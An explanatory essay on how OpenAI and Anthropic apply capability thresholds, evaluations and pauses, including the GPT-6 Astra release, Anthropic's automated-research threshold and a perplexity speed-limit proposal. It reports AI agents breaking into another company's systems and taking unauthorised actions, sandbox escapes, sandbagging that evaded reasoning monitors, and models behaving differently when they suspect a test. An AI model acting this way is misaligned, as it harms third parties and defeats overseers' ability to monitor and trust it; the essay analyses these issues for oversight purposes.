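The leading AI developers have written policies for severe dangers, such as models that help people make biological weapons. These policies define capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. The company runs evaluations to test whether a model has one of these abilities, and if it does, the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

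OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical for cybersecurity. A model meets the definition if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

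No company can test that definition directly, because it can't run a model against other people's critical systems. Its staff have to judge from benchmarks and experiments whether the model meets the definition.

| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own specialists, with outside reviewers for some reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy |
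| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | Staff who prepare a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable | The company's own governance bodies |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two company officials "the ultimate determination" on whether an assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group likewise sends its guidance to the company's leadership "for final decisions".

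The wording leaves these people a lot of discretion. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't set a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two executives could read the same test results and disagree about whether the risk was "sufficiently" small without either of them breaking the policy.

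GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

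Under Anthropic's new policy, a bad evaluation result isn't enough by itself to oblige the company to delay a model. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has good safety measures. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. Both promises depend on information about competitors' unreleased models that Anthropic admits it will often lack. Its argument for the change is reasonable, since a careful company that stops alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace.

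### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to show that a model was safe before leaving out stronger safeguards, rather than to show that it was dangerous before adding them. A model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Otherwise it needed a stronger set called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

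When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't shown that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but it couldn't rule that out. It therefore applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which included automatic filters for dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. If its rule had required proof of danger, the same test results would not have triggered these safeguards.

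Anthropic's decision to add the safeguards makes sense because, if they were needed, leaving them out might have let the model help someone cause many deaths. Adding them unnecessarily would mean extra work and filters that refuse some harmless questions.

Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold gets harder as models approach it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had already promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A company that acts as though a threshold has been crossed no longer needs to determine whether it has, but does need good evidence that its safeguards work.

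### The four weeks before GPT-6 Astra's release

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra are the best-documented case of an evaluation changing a company's plans. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

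OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also used two unreported flaws, which it could hardly have memorised. Outside the benchmarks, experts watched it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical.

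OpenAI released Astra two days later, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, but it doesn't say how much earlier Astra would have come out without the delays.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both Astra's results and a security incident as reasons for slowing down. Shortly before, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

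It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). OpenAI therefore adds other layers, such as filters and account checks. It judged the combination sufficient, but its announcement doesn't include an overall success rate for attackers or the rate that would have been too high.

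One unfavourable result didn't delay Astra's launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal misbehaviour there. OpenAI called this a trend it takes seriously. But it also had evidence that Astra broke fewer rules, and the two cybersecurity thresholds don't cover how easy a model is to monitor. OpenAI judged that other evidence outweighed the result, and no rule determined how to make that judgement. The GPT-4o launch is a clearer case of a company overruling a warning, though that warning came from testers' impressions and didn't involve a threshold.

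### Pauses after tests went wrong

Anthropic initially took a different position from OpenAI. In mid-August, it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it, too, had paused some training. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the pause covered unreleased models, lasted several weeks and followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

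Both incidents happened during tests in which Anthropic's models were deliberately run without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In one, an outside company had set up the test environment incorrectly and left it connected to the internet.

At both companies, then, what an agent did to its surroundings during a test influenced training more than its score did. A pass rate would have shown executives how many security problems the agents could solve, but the break-in showed them that OpenAI's own research systems couldn't contain the agents. The break-in was also much harder to explain away, because it had harmed another company.

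### A threshold met by expected models

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities that is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

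If progress is twice as fast, two years of progress happen in one. Suppose that in a normal year, a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient. Together these have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power. Two normal years multiply to 9 × 9, so one year at double speed would have the effect of an 81-fold increase.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as explaining that it relied on expected models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document that reports a model's safety tests), Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".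 Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on a forecast gives a company time to build safeguards before they are needed. If a safeguard takes six months to build and a better model arrives every three, a company that waits for a model to cross the threshold will have built two more before the safeguard is ready. But outsiders can't rerun a forecast as they could a test, and a company under pressure could just as easily forecast that its models would stay below the threshold. METR thought the models in use in July had plausibly crossed it already.

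Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself. In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold referred to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that an unchanged overall pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace gives less reason to expect. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the July change, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to avoid its own rule, though a company trying to do so might have made the same changes.

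Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to stop when a model meets the threshold. It lists work the company plans to do, such as carrying out ambitious security projects, keeping complete logs of important AI development and having AI systems search them for problems, and getting outside review of its risk reports. The strictest rule on outside review applies to reports that cover a model past the threshold and omit important information. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 isn't past the threshold, so that rule may not apply until a later model.

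Three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic slowed down. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the company had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to strengthen its security first. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that over 100 staff were moving to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

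A training delay limits this risk more than a release pause does, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. It is unclear whether the threshold caused the delay. The reports attribute it to safety and security work falling behind, and none cites a particular evaluation result.

### Why good news is weaker evidence

If the shop's assistant refunds the wrong customer once, the team knows it can happen, but 200 tests without a wrong refund are much weaker evidence that it can't, because an untested request might still trigger one. The same is true of tests for dangerous abilities. When Astra broke out of a browser, OpenAI could inspect the attack and confirm that it worked. If Astra had failed, the cause could have been a lack of ability, a poor prompt or too few attempts.

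Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. Its tests would detect the ability 60% of the time if it existed, and would never raise a false alarm. A positive result would show that the model has the ability, but a negative one would only lower the chance from 20% to about 9% (0.08 / 0.88). If the tests detected the ability 90% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance to about 2.4%.

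Companies can miss a model's ability because they don't try hard enough to bring it out, which researchers call under-elicitation. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's abilities as a result. But allowing more attempts can change a result considerably. A model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 64% of the time.

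A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without alerting the monitors that read its reasoning. The company had pushed the model to evade them, so the result doesn't show that Astra chooses to sandbag. Still, a lack of alerts from those monitors is poor evidence that a low score reflects the model's real ability.

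Alarming results can also be wrong, for example if a model got a perfect score because it had memorised the questions. But a company can usually check an alarming result by looking at what the model did, while it can't examine an attack the model never attempted.

### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, and tested whether Mythos 5.2 would break out of it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates from the system card.

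| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. But the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

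The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that Anthropic has made the model better behaved, or that the model behaves well when it thinks it's being tested. Suppose it suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios and behaved perfectly in those. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that it broke out in 31% of the rest, which isn't far below the old model's rate. We can't tell from the figures in the table whether this happened or the model really improved.

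A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. It would help to know how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so almost as often as it does in tests, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. But if it suspects a test only when there is one, it can tell the two apart, and a good result means much less. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed the possibility that its models notice tests more often than it believes as a limitation of its analysis.

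Tests based on real work should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is better evidence than an artificial scenario. But if the flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the improvement could have come from Astra revealing less of its reasoning.

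### Perplexity as a speed limit

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this with perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

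Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

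Perplexity needs no grader, and averaging it over millions of tokens leaves little random error. A company can also calculate it before training the model to use tools or carry out tasks, so a limit based on it could take effect before the model can do much harm.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

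The first objection is that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, may not be a valid measure of capability. A model learns to predict text in the first stage of training, but reinforcement learning, better tools and more time to think can all make it more capable without improving its predictions. Perplexity also provides no obvious threshold for human-level ability, because language models passed people at predicting the next token years ago but remained worse at many other things.

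A company near a limit would want its model to look weak, which is the opposite of what companies normally want from a benchmark. To game the test, it could leave the kinds of writing the test uses, such as old novels, out of the training data. The model would then be worse at predicting that writing but just as good at writing attack code.

Kaplan's third objection is the most serious for OpenAI's proposal. In August OpenAI wrote that it had considered reinforcement learning runs on its most advanced models among its highest-risk work, because they combine strong abilities with access to tools and networks. A limit on perplexity that did not restrict this training could steer companies towards the work that OpenAI had just paused on safety grounds.

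Perplexity could still serve as one warning sign among several. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, so the dispute is not about whether to have limits.

The companies could test perplexity as a measure of capability before they adopt a limit based on it. They could compare perplexity with success on long tasks across several versions of one model that differ only in how much reinforcement learning they received. If success varied widely while perplexity barely changed, a limit on perplexity wouldn't limit what the models can do. They could also pay an independent team to make a model as capable as possible while staying within the limit. OpenAI could calculate whether any limit it would have accepted a year ago would have been reached before Astra became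 Critical.
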